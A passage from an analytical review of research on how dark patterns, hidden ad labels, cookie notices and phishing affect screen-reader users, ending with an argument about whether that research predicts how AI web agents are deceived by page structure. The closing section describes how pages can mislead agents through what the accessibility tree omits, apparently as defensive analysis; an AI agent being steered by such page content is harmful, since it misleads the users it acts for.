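The club offer is harder to judge. A screen reader gives the green button and the pale "No thanks" link equal prominence, so the colour can't steer a listener towards joining. This suggests that the screen reader removes the manipulation, but Stanczyk and colleagues rate screen readers as strongly amplifying false hierarchy. They cite the woman who said of the screens in SocialGram, "Everything sounded the same to me", and who couldn't tell what was important and what was only information.

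Her confusion shows that visual emphasis also has honest uses. On a well-designed page, size and contrast help people find the main button and skip the small print. Screen-reader users miss this help as well as the steering that emphasis can do. But being confused is different from being steered towards the expensive plan, and the study did not test whether screen-reader users chose the highlighted option less often than people who could see it. That would require showing both groups versions of the page with and without the emphasis and recording what they chose. Until someone runs this test, the strong rating for screen readers is based only on how hard participants found the screens.

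Visual emphasis is also evidence that a shop is trying to influence its customers. In the interviews by Lewis and colleagues, one participant who can see the screen had noticed that the options "they don't want you to pick" are often greyed out, and took the grey as a warning about the shop. A person who only hears "No thanks, link" gets a fair choice on this page, but no such warning, and no hint that the shop may have done something worse further down.

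The missing evidence can also make it harder to complain. In their crawl of websites, Clarke and Mehrnezhad found that 17% of those with a cookie notice made the option to reject cookies less visually prominent, which they count as a breach of UK rules. Someone who hears the accept and reject buttons in the same tone can't directly detect the breach. Losing the emphasis can protect that person's choice, but it also leaves them without knowledge that would help with later choices.

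The protection a screen reader offers also depends on the order of the items. Stanczyk and colleagues argue that the order in which elements are read aloud acts as its own hierarchy for screen-reader users. In SocialGram, the checkboxes came underneath the main registration button, and a participant who used magnification found this very unintuitive. Someone listening in that order would reach the button before learning about the checkboxes. In the lamp shop, a listener hears "Join and save" before "No thanks", and if she presses the first button that sounds like a way forward, she joins the club, regardless of the buttons' colours. A shop could choose this order deliberately or get it by accident from an ordinary layout.

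Five screen-reader users said they had noticed false hierarchy, but their answers are inconclusive. Six of the 11 reported some remaining sight, so a few may have seen the larger buttons. Others may have been thinking of the order of the buttons, or of how confusing the page was in general.

### Dark patterns that backfire

The extra effort that dark patterns demand of screen-reader users does not always benefit the company. Several participants in the study by Lewis and colleagues gave up on services whose dark patterns had become unbearable through a screen reader, and one participant called this "backfiring".

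Countdowns were a common cause. A shop uses one to hurry customers into buying, but a screen reader that keeps announcing it slows them down. A blind woman described having 15 minutes for a purchase and hearing the countdown in the background while she tried to pay. Sometimes she switched to her braille display, and if the countdown took that over as well, she had to get sighted help. Another woman said timers make her less likely to use a service. In *Access Over Deception*, Pellkvist, Seaborn and Kojima (2026) reviewed deceptive patterns against the WCAG accessibility guidelines and identified countdown timers as one of three that can conflict with them.

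Advertisements backfired in much the same way. One participant's screen reader got stuck repeating "video ends in 30 seconds", and she went to another website. Another person could not close a subscription pop-up and switched to a different news source. A blind man could not finish what he was doing on Home Depot's site because of pop-ups asking him to subscribe. The motion-sensitive participant felt ill when a carousel of advertisements began to spin, and said the spinning made them less likely to look at the advertisements.

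These accounts can't show how many others stayed and bought something, but the same countdowns and pop-ups did work as intended on some participants. The man who had to type his card number against a spoken countdown also said a timer on a ticketing site made him feel he had "better really decide" because the offer would last only ten more minutes. The woman who subscribed to a "free" service to get rid of its advertisement did what the advertiser wanted, for the same reason that others left.

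When a customer gives up, the company loses only if it needed her to finish. The lamp shop needs a completed purchase, so a clock that drives the customer away costs it $40. A service that makes deletion difficult keeps the account if the user stops halfway. Assistive amplification should therefore help obstruction more reliably than urgency or nagging. Metz counts abandoning a process as one way people cope with dark patterns, but a user who abandons a cancellation keeps paying.

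Skipping content can also weaken some dark patterns and strengthen others. Screen-reader users in SocialGram tended to skip the emotional wording and react only when they heard "continue to delete". However, their accounts were less than an hour old and held no memories worth keeping, so the wording was easy to resist. One of the women whom Lewis and colleagues interviewed thought that skipping some dark patterns without knowing it "could be an advantage". She is probably right about guilt-inducing messages and sales talk, which can't influence customers who don't hear them. But skipping makes a pre-ticked box more effective, because customers who don't hear it don't know to untick it.

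## Disguised advertisements and cookie notices that lose their disclosures

Disclosure loss occurs when a page shows a disclosure on screen but a screen-reader user never hears it, hears it too late to use it, or hears it apart from the thing it describes. A customer who doesn't hear the word "Ad" can't take it into account when she judges an offer.

All three can happen with the ad for LED bulbs on the lamp shop's checkout page, and the page can look the same on screen each time. The "Ad" label is currently a background image, which the screen reader doesn't announce. If the shop replaces the image with real text but puts that text after the link in the code, the listener hears "Warm LED bulbs, $8.99, link", and if she presses Enter straight away, she leaves before hearing "Ad". If the text is a separate item before the link, someone who listens line by line hears it in time, but someone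 who jumps from link to link with the K key skips it.

The listener hears nothing untrue in any of them. Because a fact is missing, she wrongly concludes that the shop sells the bulbs. If the picture advertised a loan and its alt text read "LED bulbs", the alt text would be a false statement. Researchers can find a missing disclosure by comparing the screen with what the screen reader says, but to find a false statement they have to check the spoken words against the picture or the facts. A false statement is also harder for the listener to detect. A gap such as an unlabelled button may make her suspicious, but a plausible description gives her no reason to look further.

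### An advertisement in a list of flights

*Detecting Deceptive Dark-Pattern Web Advertisements for Blind Screen-Reader Users* (Kodandaram, Sunkara and colleagues, 2023) describes an advertisement on the travel site Kayak for Priceline, another travel site. It appeared in a list of flights from Norfolk, Virginia, to Washington and resembled the flights around it. A sighted traveller could see the name "Priceline" on the advertisement, but the screen reader read the name only as "image".

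The name was probably a picture without alt text or any other accessible name, so the screen reader would have only its role, "image", to announce. That tells the listener something is there, which the lamp shop's background image does not. But on a travel site, an unnamed image could just as well be an airline's logo. She may not learn that this result was different until she has followed the link and realized she is no longer on Kayak.

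The case appears alongside interviews with 18 blind people. The researchers excluded people with low vision who might read with a magnifier. Each interview lasted about 45 minutes over Zoom, and participants could share their screens to show a problem on a live website. Eleven said advertisements placed to blend in with the surrounding content often deceived them, and they selected these by mistake. One woman said several advertisements on travel sites had the same structure as genuine search results. It always took her a while to realise she had chosen the wrong link, and by then she had wasted a lot of time listening.

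Twelve participants had trouble telling where an advertisement ended. One described a typical advertisement as "a collection of links, images, and buttons", any of which could take her to another website. Even if a screen reader read "Ad" correctly at the start, a listener wouldn't know how many of the following items belonged to the advertisement. A sighted reader can usually see where it ends from a border or a change of background.

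Participants said deceptive advertisements had caused them to get viruses, disclose personal information, make wrong purchases and book hotels for the wrong dates. Kodandaram and colleagues don't say how many people had each problem. Fifteen of the 18 participants didn't use an ad blocker, mostly because they found it hard to install or configure one with a screen reader. Ad blockers also tend to leave a website's own promotions in place.

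The interviews show that disclosures get lost and that people remember being deceived, but they don't show how much worse off blind people are than sighted people. The researchers interviewed no sighted people, and advertisements that imitate search results can fool sighted people too. Kodandaram and colleagues argue that a wider range of advertisements can deceive screen-reader users, because even a legitimate advertisement becomes deceptive if the screen reader doesn't speak its marking. The Kayak case supports this argument but doesn't measure the difference. The researchers also built a program that detects these deceptive advertisements.

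### Alt text that misdescribes the picture

Website operators often can't control how the advertisements on their sites are labelled. A news site leases space to an advertising company, which fills it when a visitor loads the page, so the site's developers can't check the labels beforehand. In *Accessibility Issues in Ad-Driven Web Applications*, Amjad, Danish and colleagues (2024) measured how advertisements affected accessibility on 5,000 leading news and media sites. They ran IBM's accessibility checker on each site with and without an ad blocker, and attributed the difference to advertisements. They chose IBM's checker because other common ones, including Google's Lighthouse, ignore advertisements by default. A site can therefore score well on those checkers even if screen-reader users can't understand its advertisements.

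Advertisements added accessibility violations on 67% of the sites. On one local news site in Alaska, they raised the count from 126 to 279. Google's screen reader, ChromeVox, announced Taboola advertisements there only as "image", without their titles or descriptions, much as on Kayak. Across all the sites, about 99,000 advertisement elements had violations, and about 16,000 of them broke the guideline requiring text alternatives for images and other non-text content.

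Amjad and colleagues also looked for false alt text in advertisements that met the accessibility guidelines. They compared each advertisement's alt text with its image using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, and report that 27% had alt text that misrepresented the image. An ordinary accessibility checker would miss these because it checks whether alt text exists, not whether it is true. But a text can also match a picture poorly because it is vague, such as "Learn more" on a picture of a car, which is unhelpful rather than false. The 27% is therefore a better estimate of how many descriptions don't fit their pictures than of how many are untrue.

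### Advertisements that track people who are only listening

A screen-reader user usually has to move onto an advertisement to learn what it is, while a sighted visitor can simply look at it. That movement can send data to a third party, because developers can attach code to an element that runs when a pointer passes over it, when it receives keyboard focus or when the user presses a key. Clarke and Mehrnezhad report that *Unintended Privacy Risks of Using Assistive Technology on Web Applications* (Amjad, Jah and Gulzar, 2026) found that people who move through a page with a screen reader to learn its layout can inadvertently trigger tracking by advertisements.

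The 2024 study by Amjad and colleagues is consistent with this. They inspected advertisements from the top 50 news sites by hand and reported that when a user hovered over them, clicked or pressed Enter, up to 94% collected data that could identify that user. They give the 94% as a share of advertisements in one place and as a share of websites in another. The figure also combines hovering with clicking, although a person who clicks has already chosen to respond, so it doesn't show how many advertisements would record someone who only listened. Listening also doesn't always trigger the data collection. NVDA, for example, keeps its own copy of the accessibility tree, and a user can read text in that copy without necessarily moving the focus on the page.

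Sighted users have some of this burden too, because a mouse pointer also crosses advertisements on its way elsewhere, so Clarke and Mehrnezhad go too far in saying that sighted users don't have it. But a sighted visitor can identify an advertisement without moving the pointer. The harm is a loss of privacy rather than a false belief. A missing disclosure makes it worse, because a screen-reader user has to explore more of the advertisement before she knows what it is.

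### Cookie notices tested by hand

A cookie notice should tell visitors that a site wants to track them and let them refuse before tracking starts. Clarke, Mehrnezhad and Toreini (2023), in *Invisible, Unreadable, and Inaudible Cookie Notices*, tested 46 of the most popular websites in the UK between April and October 2022. Of these, 35 showed a notice, and the researchers listened to each one with NVDA and with JAWS, a commercial screen reader.

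The cookie notice on the Daily Mail's site filled a large part of the screen, but the listener heard advertisements first. PayPal's notice was at the bottom of the window, and the listener heard the whole body of the page before it. Neither JAWS nor NVDA could read Reddit's notice, even when the researchers used a mouse. JAWS could read the other 34 notices, but NVDA did not read five of them, so whether a listener hears a disclosure can depend on their software.

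Screen readers sometimes gave more information than the screen did. JAWS read a button that showed only "Accept all" as "Accept the use of cookies and other data for the purposes described". A blind visitor who jumped straight to this button would learn more than a sighted visitor who read only the button.

Clarke and colleagues also surveyed 100 people in the UK who use assistive technology. Asked to describe problems with cookie notices in their own words, 59 reported none. But when given a list of possible problems, only 20% said they had encountered none of them. The most common choices, with 28 people each, were unclear response options and being unable to leave a notice. The list may have reminded people of real problems, or led them to choose things they hadn't considered problems before.

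About a fifth of the respondents said they accept cookies even though they would prefer to do something else. When asked why someone might be unable to respond to a notice, 37 suggested technical faults and 16 suggested malicious behaviour. One asked whether sites were trying to "force you to accept by pretending it's broken". The survey provides little evidence about screen readers in particular, because only 42 of the 100 respondents used one and half used magnification software. It also had no sighted comparison group, and many sighted people presumably accept cookies just to get rid of the notice.

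### A screen reader on 2,061 websites

For the 2026 study, Clarke and Mehrnezhad took 3,000 addresses from a ranking of websites by popularity: the top 1,000, 1,000 at random from the next 9,000, and 1,000 from further down. A program opened each address in Chrome while NVDA was running, and an add-on recorded the text NVDA would read aloud.

The program could not load 939 of the addresses, or 31%. That figure overstates the loss of usable sites, because 498 of the addresses had no public address record, and most of those belong to infrastructure that serves no pages to people. Some of the other failures were avoidable, because the program tried only secure connections and never added "www" to an address. When the researchers checked again four months later, they found evidence that these omissions had excluded 157 sites, including those of Delta Air Lines and the University of Virginia.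 Another 99 sites refused access, typically because they block automated visitors. The results therefore describe the 2,061 sites that loaded, of which 1,058 had a cookie notice.

The table shows how the program judged four properties of these notices, next to the results from 2022.

| Property | Rule used in 2026 | 2026, NVDA (1,058 notices) | 2022, NVDA (35 notices) | 2022, JAWS (35 notices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
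| Readable | NVDA speaks a word such as "cookie", "consent" or "privacy" anywhere on the page | 95% | 83% | 97% |
| Announced immediately | At most 30 words come before the first such word | 39% | 57% | 63% |
| Meaningful title | A heading on the page contains such a word | 37% | 54% | 54% |
| Descriptive button label | At least one accept or reject button has a word such as "cookies" or "data" in its label | 42% | 14% | 31% |

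The program searched for keywords, which is a rough way to check whether a screen reader read a notice aloud. An ordinary privacy policy link at the foot of the page is enough to make a notice count as readable, so the true share is probably below 95%. The same link could make a notice that was never read aloud look like one that was read late. Where the program found a keyword, the median number of words before it was 165, which takes 33 seconds to hear at 300 words a minute, a speed that some experienced users choose. Even then, some listeners may have reached only the privacy link and not the notice.

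The test for titles errs in the other direction. A notice with an accessible name but no heading would fail, even though NVDA would normally announce the name when the user enters the notice. Clarke and Mehrnezhad conclude that most notices are unnamed dialogs, but a test of headings can't establish that.

The test for labels has some odd results. "Accept all", the most common label for accepting, fails because it doesn't mention cookies or data. "Consent", which 105 sites used, passes because the word is on the list. A label can also fail even if nothing is lost when it is read aloud, since "Accept all" is the same two words on screen and in speech. But a listener who jumps straight to the button may miss the explanation around it.

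The table doesn't show a trend over four years, because the websites and the rules both changed. In 2022 a notice had to be the first thing spoken after the page title. The 2026 rule was looser, allowing 30 words, yet fewer notices passed. Only 36% of notices among the top 1,000 sites passed in 2026, so the less popular sites don't explain the lower figure. The rise in descriptive labels may be due to the lenient rule, which required only one good button. In both studies, though, screen readers could apparently speak most notices, but far fewer notices came early or had a heading. Users thus seem to miss the disclosures in cookie notices more often because the notice is read late or lacks a heading than because it isn't read at all.

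On nearly one in five sites, the cookie notice contained the page's only main landmark, the marker that lets a screen-reader user jump to the main content. Answering the notice removed the landmark along with it, so the user then had to move through the header item by item.

Both studies tested for missing, late or detached disclosures, but not for false ones. A site full of trackers could pass all four tests if its notice was spoken at once under a clear heading, even if the notice claimed that the site used only essential cookies. Clarke and Mehrnezhad came closer to testing honesty when they recorded the sites' network traffic. Of the 602 sites on which the program managed to reject cookies, 62% sent more tracker requests afterwards than before. But the average for sites with a notice rose only from 43.4 requests before any choice to 44.5 after a rejection, compared with 218.5 after acceptance.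 Sites that ignore a refusal deceive sighted visitors as well as blind ones.

### Whether unlawful notices are harder to hear

Clarke and Mehrnezhad also examined whether notices that complied with UK privacy law were more accessible. They counted a notice as compliant if it offered a direct way to reject cookies and didn't make the accept button more prominent. By this standard, 528 notices complied and 530 did not. Compliant notices more often had descriptive button labels (54% against 31%) and a title (41% against 33%), and they were easier to operate by keyboard (98% against 88%). They were no more likely to be announced immediately, and about as likely to be readable.

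The researchers call this a systemic correlation but report no effect sizes. Cramér's V measures the association between two classifications, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The researchers' percentages give values of about 0.23 for labels, 0.2 for keyboard use and 0.08 for titles, so these links are fairly weak.

They do report effect sizes for two related comparisons, and these are also small. Notices that highlighted the accept button did worse on labels (V = 0.16), keyboard use (0.14) and titles (0.09), but better on immediate announcement (0.11). Sites that failed the label test sent a median of 24 tracker requests after a rejection, compared with 16 for sites that passed. The effect size for that difference was 0.17, on a different scale where 0 also means no association. The effect size was 0.10 for late announcements, and there was no significant difference for titles.

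The link between compliance and descriptive labels comes partly from how the tests are defined. A notice can comply only if it offers a way to reject, and it passes the label test if any one of its buttons is descriptive. A notice with the buttons "Accept" and "Reject non-essential" can pass both tests, but if the site removes the second button, the notice fails both. A site's popularity may explain some of the rest of the link. In the least popular group of sites, 27% of notices had a descriptive label, compared with 51% in the top 1,000, and notices that offered no choice were more common.

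Listening for bad labels would therefore do little to help a regulator find unlawful notices, since 46% of the compliant notices also failed the label test. On about six in ten sites that obey the privacy rules, a blind visitor still has to get through more than 30 words before the first mention of cookies.

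## Phishing and scams met through a screen reader

The websites with cookie notices were what they claimed to be, but the sender of a phishing email uses a false identity and has no wish to disclose anything. To spot the fraud, the recipient depends on the sender's mistakes, such as a misspelt word or a blurred logo, and on warnings from the email service or browser. A screen reader makes some of these mistakes easier to notice and hides others. It can read most warnings aloud, but its users often skip them.

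### Signs of fraud on the screen and in speech

Suppose an email claims to come from a large online shop and asks a customer to confirm her card details. The table shows how she would encounter some common signs of fraud through a screen reader.

| Sign | On the screen | Through a screen reader |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred or outdated logo | Visible at a glance | The alt text, which can name the real shop, or just "image" |
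| Clumsy layout | Visible at a glance | Mostly lost |
| Padlock | An icon beside the web address | Outside the page, so she has to go and look for it |
| Red warning banner | Stands out from the message | The words of the warning, in the same voice as everything else |
| Misspelt word | Easy to skim over | Often sounds wrong |
| "arnazon" for "amazon" | Almost identical | Sounds different |
| "citybank" for "citibank" | One letter differs | Sounds the same |
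| Link that leads somewhere unexpected | The address appears when the pointer rests on the link | The link's text; the address takes an extra step |
| Message that is only a picture | Reads like any other email | Silence, or "image" |

The "arnazon" example comes from a participant in Sharevski and Zeidieh's 2024 study, *Assessing Suspicious Emails with Banner Warnings Among Blind and Low-Vision Users*. A blog post, *How To Recognize Phishing Attempts With Low Vision*, lists the opposite problem, addresses that sound alike, as a risk. A screen-reader user can detect either trick by having the address read character by character, but that is slow, and she needs a reason to do it. The post also notes that people who modify their display to read more easily may not see odd formatting and logo designs, so they too can miss some visual signs.

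Missing a visual sign isn't always a disadvantage. The padlock shows only that the connection is encrypted, and a phishing site can have one. A blurred logo may alert sighted readers, but scammers can easily make a perfect copy that reassures them. A screen-reader user misses both the warning and the reassurance, unless the alt text gives the shop's name, so she has to rely more on the words. Sharevski and Zeidieh cite earlier research in which blind and low-vision people found well-written content more credible, even where a page's appearance might make sighted people suspicious.

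### Mistakes that people can hear

Some evidence suggests that listening to emails helps people spot phishing. *Design and Evaluation of Inclusive Email Security Indicators*, by Yu, Ashok and colleagues, summarises interviews with eight visually impaired people that Blythe and colleagues published in 2011. Blythe's team found that these users were better at identifying phishing emails because they were more cautious and because their screen readers helped them catch spelling and grammar errors. Eight interviews can show how people recognise fraud, but they are too few to establish that blind people recognise it more often. Only the help with catching errors has to do with speech, since caution would protect a sighted person too.

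Participants in Sharevski and Zeidieh's study also listened for extra or missing letters, strange addresses and random characters. One said that spam seemed to have a lot more punctuation and symbols. Another described phishing emails that put the message in an attached picture, a tactic for getting past spam filters. The screen reader read neither the sender nor the picture, which made the participant suspicious. Sharevski and Zeidieh suggest that this may give screen-reader users an advantage. The advantage is fragile because genuine senders also use pictures without alt text. Kaspersky's *How people with visual impairments can stay safe from cyberthreats* also describes apps, such as Be My Eyes, that can read out the text in a picture. Anyone who used one on the attachment would hear the fraudster's message.

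*A big phish is (not) in sight* (Janeiro, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Lisbon, examined where in an email people look for these signs, using 10 interviews, 59 forum posts and 14 lab sessions. Participants were generally aware of phishing, and their screen readers were crucial in recognising it. They discarded some emails without opening them, after hearing an unlikely sender, an unexpected request or a strange link in the inbox preview. Once they opened an email, though, they often ignored the sender and went straight to the content. If that sounded legitimate, they judged the email safe without examining it closely.

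Speech therefore helps most against careless fraudsters. If a message has no mistakes, a listener who has skipped the sender can judge it by little except whether the request is plausible. Janeiro also argues that anti-phishing measures rely heavily on vision, so the email service's warning may not help the listener either.

### Email warnings that people skip

Yu and colleagues tested Gmail's warnings in two studies with different participants. In the first, 21 people with visual impairments played a manager's assistant and went through three emails in an account the researchers had set up. Two were phishing emails, which Gmail marked with a red question mark on the sender's picture. Twelve people switched to Gmail's basic HTML view, a simpler version of the page, and the warnings disappeared. Of the nine who stayed in the standard view, only two noticed a warning without help, one only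 after the researchers asked whether the emails were legitimate.

The main study had 20 new participants, 15 blind and five with low vision. Each read five emails, including three phishing emails that imitated Google, Apple and Hulu. One of the two genuine emails carried a warning too, because Gmail sometimes flags genuine mail by mistake. The researchers told participants that some emails might come with a warning and asked them to listen to it.

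Of the eight people who used the standard view, seven still missed the question mark on one email and six missed it on another. None missed the two warnings that Gmail showed as banners. The question mark is in the email's header, among links such as "reply" and "print", and screen-reader users skip these with shortcut keys to reach the message. The banner is at the start of the message and contains a heading and a link, so the same shortcut keys land on it. In the HTML view, all the warnings are in the header, and six of the 12 people who used this view missed a warning that had no link. One participant let the screen reader read whole emails from the inbox list, where Gmail shows no warning.

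The researchers also designed a warning for screen-reader users. When the email opens, a bell rings and a voice tells the user to press a shortcut key, which opens a warning that covers the whole page. Nine of the eleven participants who tried this design first noticed all four warnings, compared with none of the nine who started with Gmail's design. Part of the new warning's advantage may come from novelty, since participants had not had time to get used to the bell.

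Noticing a warning did not always prevent a mistake. Five of the 20 participants judged a phishing email legitimate after noticing its warning. One misunderstanding was that the warning meant only that the sender used an email service other than Gmail. Another participant noticed every warning in the new design but trusted the content of all three phishing emails. False warnings also misled people. On first reading, nine people noticed the new design's mistaken warning on the genuine email, and three of them took the email for phishing, while nobody who missed the warning did.

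Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the new design on how well people detected phishing, though the study was too small to rule one out. They report that people who started with Gmail's warnings caught more phishing emails when they read the same emails again with the new design, and that the share who caught all three rose from 44% to 64%. But only nine people started with Gmail's warnings, and 64% is not a possible share of nine. The other group had 11 people, and seven out of 11 is 64%, so the two figures may describe different people. Any real improvement could also come partly from reading the emails a second time.

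### Warnings in people's own accounts

People may behave differently when the email isn't theirs, so Sharevski and Zeidieh asked 21 blind and low-vision people to open their own accounts on their own devices during an audio call of about 45 minutes. Eighteen used a screen reader and three used a magnifier. The researchers sent them to the spam folder, where emails with warnings usually end up. To make sure participants met a phishing warning, the researchers had secretly triggered a genuine sign-up email from Amazon Web Services that Gmail tends to flag as phishing. It reached 14 of the 19 Gmail users. The other two participants used Outlook.

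Most of the Gmail users could hear or see the phishing banner, but many missed or ignored it until the researchers pointed them back to it. Participants who used a fast screen-reader speed couldn't tell whether the warning was part of the email's header. Several heard the word "phishing" before the sender and subject, although the banner on the screen doesn't contain that word. This warning was earlier and clearer than the one a sighted reader gets, but it didn't help much because they were listening for the sender and subject and didn't expect anything before them.

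Those who heard the whole warning often found it unclear. One participant wanted to know who was trying to steal personal information. Another didn't know where a report would go after pressing "Report not spam", or whether it would stop Gmail from misfiling that sender's emails again. Participants also paid less attention to the banners after the first one. They had some reason to, since important emails regularly landed in their spam folders. One participant whose login codes went to spam was locked out for longer and had to make phone calls. A security measure can take more effort for the people it serves least well. Akanda, Mahdad and Saxena (2026) similarly argue in *Broken Access* that login methods focus mainly on sighted users.

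These results seem to conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, whose participants noticed every banner in the standard view. A likely reason is that 16 of the 21 people in the later study used an app rather than a browser. Yu and colleagues had found that the banner in Gmail's app lacks the heading tag that makes the desktop banner easy to reach, and they predicted that app users might miss it. Sharevski and Zeidieh did not compare app users with browser users, so this explanation is untested. Their participants also were not told to listen for warnings.

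Six of the 21 participants said they had been victims of phishing or spam. One had responded to an email asking for a new expiry date for a payment method. These reports do not give a susceptibility rate, because they cover an unknown number of scams over an unknown number of years, and the researchers recruited partly among personal acquaintances. The test email could not measure susceptibility either, because it was safe.

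### Browser warnings without the colour red

A browser warning is harder to skip than a banner because it replaces the page. Lau and Peterson (2023), in *A Research Framework and Initial Study of Browser Security*, report visits to eight visually impaired people who encountered such warnings on their own computers. Participants knew the purpose of the study and that the test pages were harmless. The fieldwork dates from 2015, and six of the eight used Internet Explorer, which Microsoft has since retired. The researchers wanted to test warnings about phishing, malicious software and faulty security certificates, but only one person completed a separate phishing scenario. This was because of technical problems and because Internet Explorer used the same page to warn about phishing and malicious software.

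Browser makers use colour, icons and large buttons to steer people towards the safe choice. The lamp shop uses the same technique to sell club membership. A screen reader removes the emphasis in both cases. Internet Explorer had an icon beside the recommended option, and the screen reader announced this icon as "Graphic recommended icon". One woman guessed that it was only a picture with alt text. Lau and Peterson conclude that participants got no benefit from colour and icons.

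The wording of the warnings did influence participants. One man noticed that the warning about malicious software said the site "is unsafe", while the certificate warning said only that it "could be unsafe", and he was more willing to ignore the second. Another participant didn't listen to the body of a warning, but he had already heard its title, which said the site had been reported as unsafe. Words in the title or at the start of a warning can therefore convey some of the danger that the color red signals to sighted people.

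In six of the 14 scenarios, participants gave familiarity with a website as a reason to ignore a warning. Two participants also trusted their antivirus software to protect them. Lau and Peterson note that earlier research found both attitudes among sighted people, so the screen reader is probably not their cause. With speech output, participants also had to work to find the options and were unsure where they led. Several didn't know whether "Click here to close the web page" would take them to their home page or back to where they had been.

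Relying on familiarity is a risky way to avoid phishing. Janeiro's participants protected themselves by staying on websites they had visited before and whose structure they knew. This keeps them away from unknown shops, but a phishing site imitates a known one, and a fraudster who copies a page's code also copies the headings and links that screen-reader users recognise it by.

### Scams written for blind people

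Mass-produced scams usually assume that the recipient can see. One of Sharevski and Zeidieh's participants regarded car insurance offers as an obvious sign of phishing or spam, because the senders didn't know that the participant couldn't drive. A fraudster who knows that someone is blind can avoid this mistake, and could also exploit two habits described in the blog post on phishing and low vision. People may accept an unusual login method because they think their assistive technology requires it, and they may open attachments without thinking because they often receive accessible documents that way.

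Khan, Atique and Javed (2024), in *Investigating Phishing Threats in the Email Browsing Experience of Visually Impaired Individuals*, gave 11 visually impaired people in Pakistan phishing emails aimed at their particular vulnerabilities. The participants had difficulty detecting the emails. This would be targeted deception, and hearing every word correctly gives little protection against it. The study is qualitative, so it can show what goes wrong but not how often.

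Napoli, Baig and colleagues (2021), in *I'm Literally Just Hoping This Will Work*, observed people with visual disabilities using Gmail, Amazon and a phishing site that imitated CNIB, a Canadian organisation for blind people that participants knew well. Severe usability problems led participants to take risks or compromise between accessibility and security. The researchers also found that software meant to help, including the screen reader JAWS, could make risks harder to identify. According to Lau and Peterson, assistive technology presented some signs of phishing misleadingly. A misleading sign, like false alt text on an advertisement, is harder to detect than a missing one.

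### Are screen-reader users easier to deceive?

Writers disagree about whether phishing is a greater threat to people with visual impairments than to sighted people. Kaspersky, a company that sells security software, says people with visual impairments find it even harder to spot a fake website. Mossano and colleagues, who are developing an anti-phishing tool for visually impaired people called SMILE4VIP, consider both groups equally threatened. Blythe's team thought the people they interviewed were better than sighted people at spotting phishing.

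The research can't settle this because it includes no controlled comparison with sighted people. Yu and colleagues, Sharevski and Zeidieh, and Lau and Peterson had no sighted group. Seven out of eight people missed a warning shown as a small question mark, but nobody measured how many sighted people would have noticed it. Earlier research that Sharevski and Zeidieh review found that people in general often ignore warnings that don't interrupt them.

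The evidence suggests that screen-reader users are deceived by different things than sighted users are. A copied logo or polished layout is unlikely to fool them, and they may catch a misspelling that a sighted reader skims over. But they are more likely to be fooled by addresses that sound alike and to miss warnings placed among links they normally skip. The evidence is strongest for the missed warnings, because Yu and colleagues observed them directly and traced them to the warning's position and code. The evidence that screen-reader users are better at catching misspellings comes mainly from interviews.

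An experiment could test whether screen-reader users and sighted people are deceived by different things by giving both groups two versions of the same phishing email, one with a crude logo and faultless text, the other with a perfect logo and several misspellings. If they are, sighted people should do better on the first version and screen-reader users on the second. If screen-reader users did worse on both, they would be easier to deceive with this type of email. The overall risk would still depend on which emails fraudsters send, because hearing misspellings doesn't help when an email has none.

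## The argument from screen-reader users to AI agents, premise by premise

What is known about screen-reader users would help predict what deceives web agents if four premises held:

1. Agents and screen-reader users receive the same representation of a page.
2. Much deception works through what that representation omits or distorts.
3. Agents and screen-reader users respond to omissions in similar ways.
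4. The people who build pages treat both kinds of reader alike.

The first two premises concern information. If they are true, the lamp shop's advertisement for LED bulbs seems like an ordinary product to both a blind customer and an agent, because its "Ad" label is only a background image. The third premise concerns what each of them does next. The fourth is needed because the research describes pages whose builders mostly didn't consider blind people, and such pages may be a poor guide to pages designed with agents in mind.

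Kumar (2026) states the first premise very boldly in *For your business to thrive in the agentic AI era*: "AI agents perceive web pages in essentially the same way as screen readers." Preety Kumar is the chief executive of Deque Systems, which sells accessibility tools and services to companies and governments, and the claim gives those customers a new reason to buy. She uses it to argue for accessible pages and does not discuss dark patterns. She can cite Google's documentation for Lighthouse, its page-auditing tool, which calls the accessibility tree the "primary data model" of agents. But she also says that an agent that can't process a page may fall back on a screenshot, which a screen reader doesn't ordinarily do.

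### Whether both receive the same page

Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* (2026) divides agents into those that use only the tree, those that work mainly from screenshots and those that combine the two. Its author is a consultant who optimises websites for machines, so he too gains if the tree matters. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), which tests how agents handle dark patterns, reports the inputs of the agents it used. The web-development site SitePoint describes most production agents as combining the tree with screenshots.

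| Agent or tool | What it receives | According to |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Playwright MCP | Accessibility tree | Search Engine Journal |
| Browser Use, an open-source agent | Screenshots and parsed HTML elements | Guo and colleagues |
| Anthropic's Computer Use | Screenshots only | Guo and colleagues |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | Screenshots only, in the version tested | Guo and colleagues |
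| The same OpenAI agent | Screenshots and page structure | SitePoint |
| Google's Project Mariner | Visual elements and page structure | SitePoint |

None of the agents that Guo and colleagues tested received the accessibility tree. Browser Use comes closest because it receives parsed HTML, but this can differ from the accessibility tree, for instance when a web developer has used ARIA to change an element's name.

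The accounts of ChatGPT Atlas also conflict. OpenAI tells website owners that Atlas uses ARIA tags, "the same labels and roles that support screen readers", to interpret a page. In Vardanyan's test, Atlas behaved like an agent that works from screenshots. Both accounts could be right if Atlas reads the page's structure from ARIA tags and uses screenshots to decide where to click, but OpenAI has not published enough to settle this. An outsider could get some evidence by changing a button's accessible name without changing how the page looks, then checking whether Atlas chooses differently.

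The first premise is therefore true of an agent that works through Playwright MCP's snapshots and false of one that receives only screenshots. Sighted people are the better precedent for a screenshot-only agent, since it sees the green club button and perhaps the tiny "Ad". Agents with both inputs are harder to classify, because the screenshot could supply what the accessibility tree lacks, but only if the model uses it. A model that has already read `link "Warm LED bulbs, $8.99"` may not check the screenshot for an "Ad" label.

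### How much deception depends on what the tree leaves out

In the crawl by Mathur and colleagues, 1,485 of the 1,818 dark patterns (82%) fell into the categories of urgency, scarcity or social proof. These patterns consist mostly of words, which the accessibility tree preserves. The true share is probably lower, because the crawl favoured patterns made of words. Even so, a large part of what shops do to influence customers doesn't depend on omissions, and research on screen readers offers little special insight into it.

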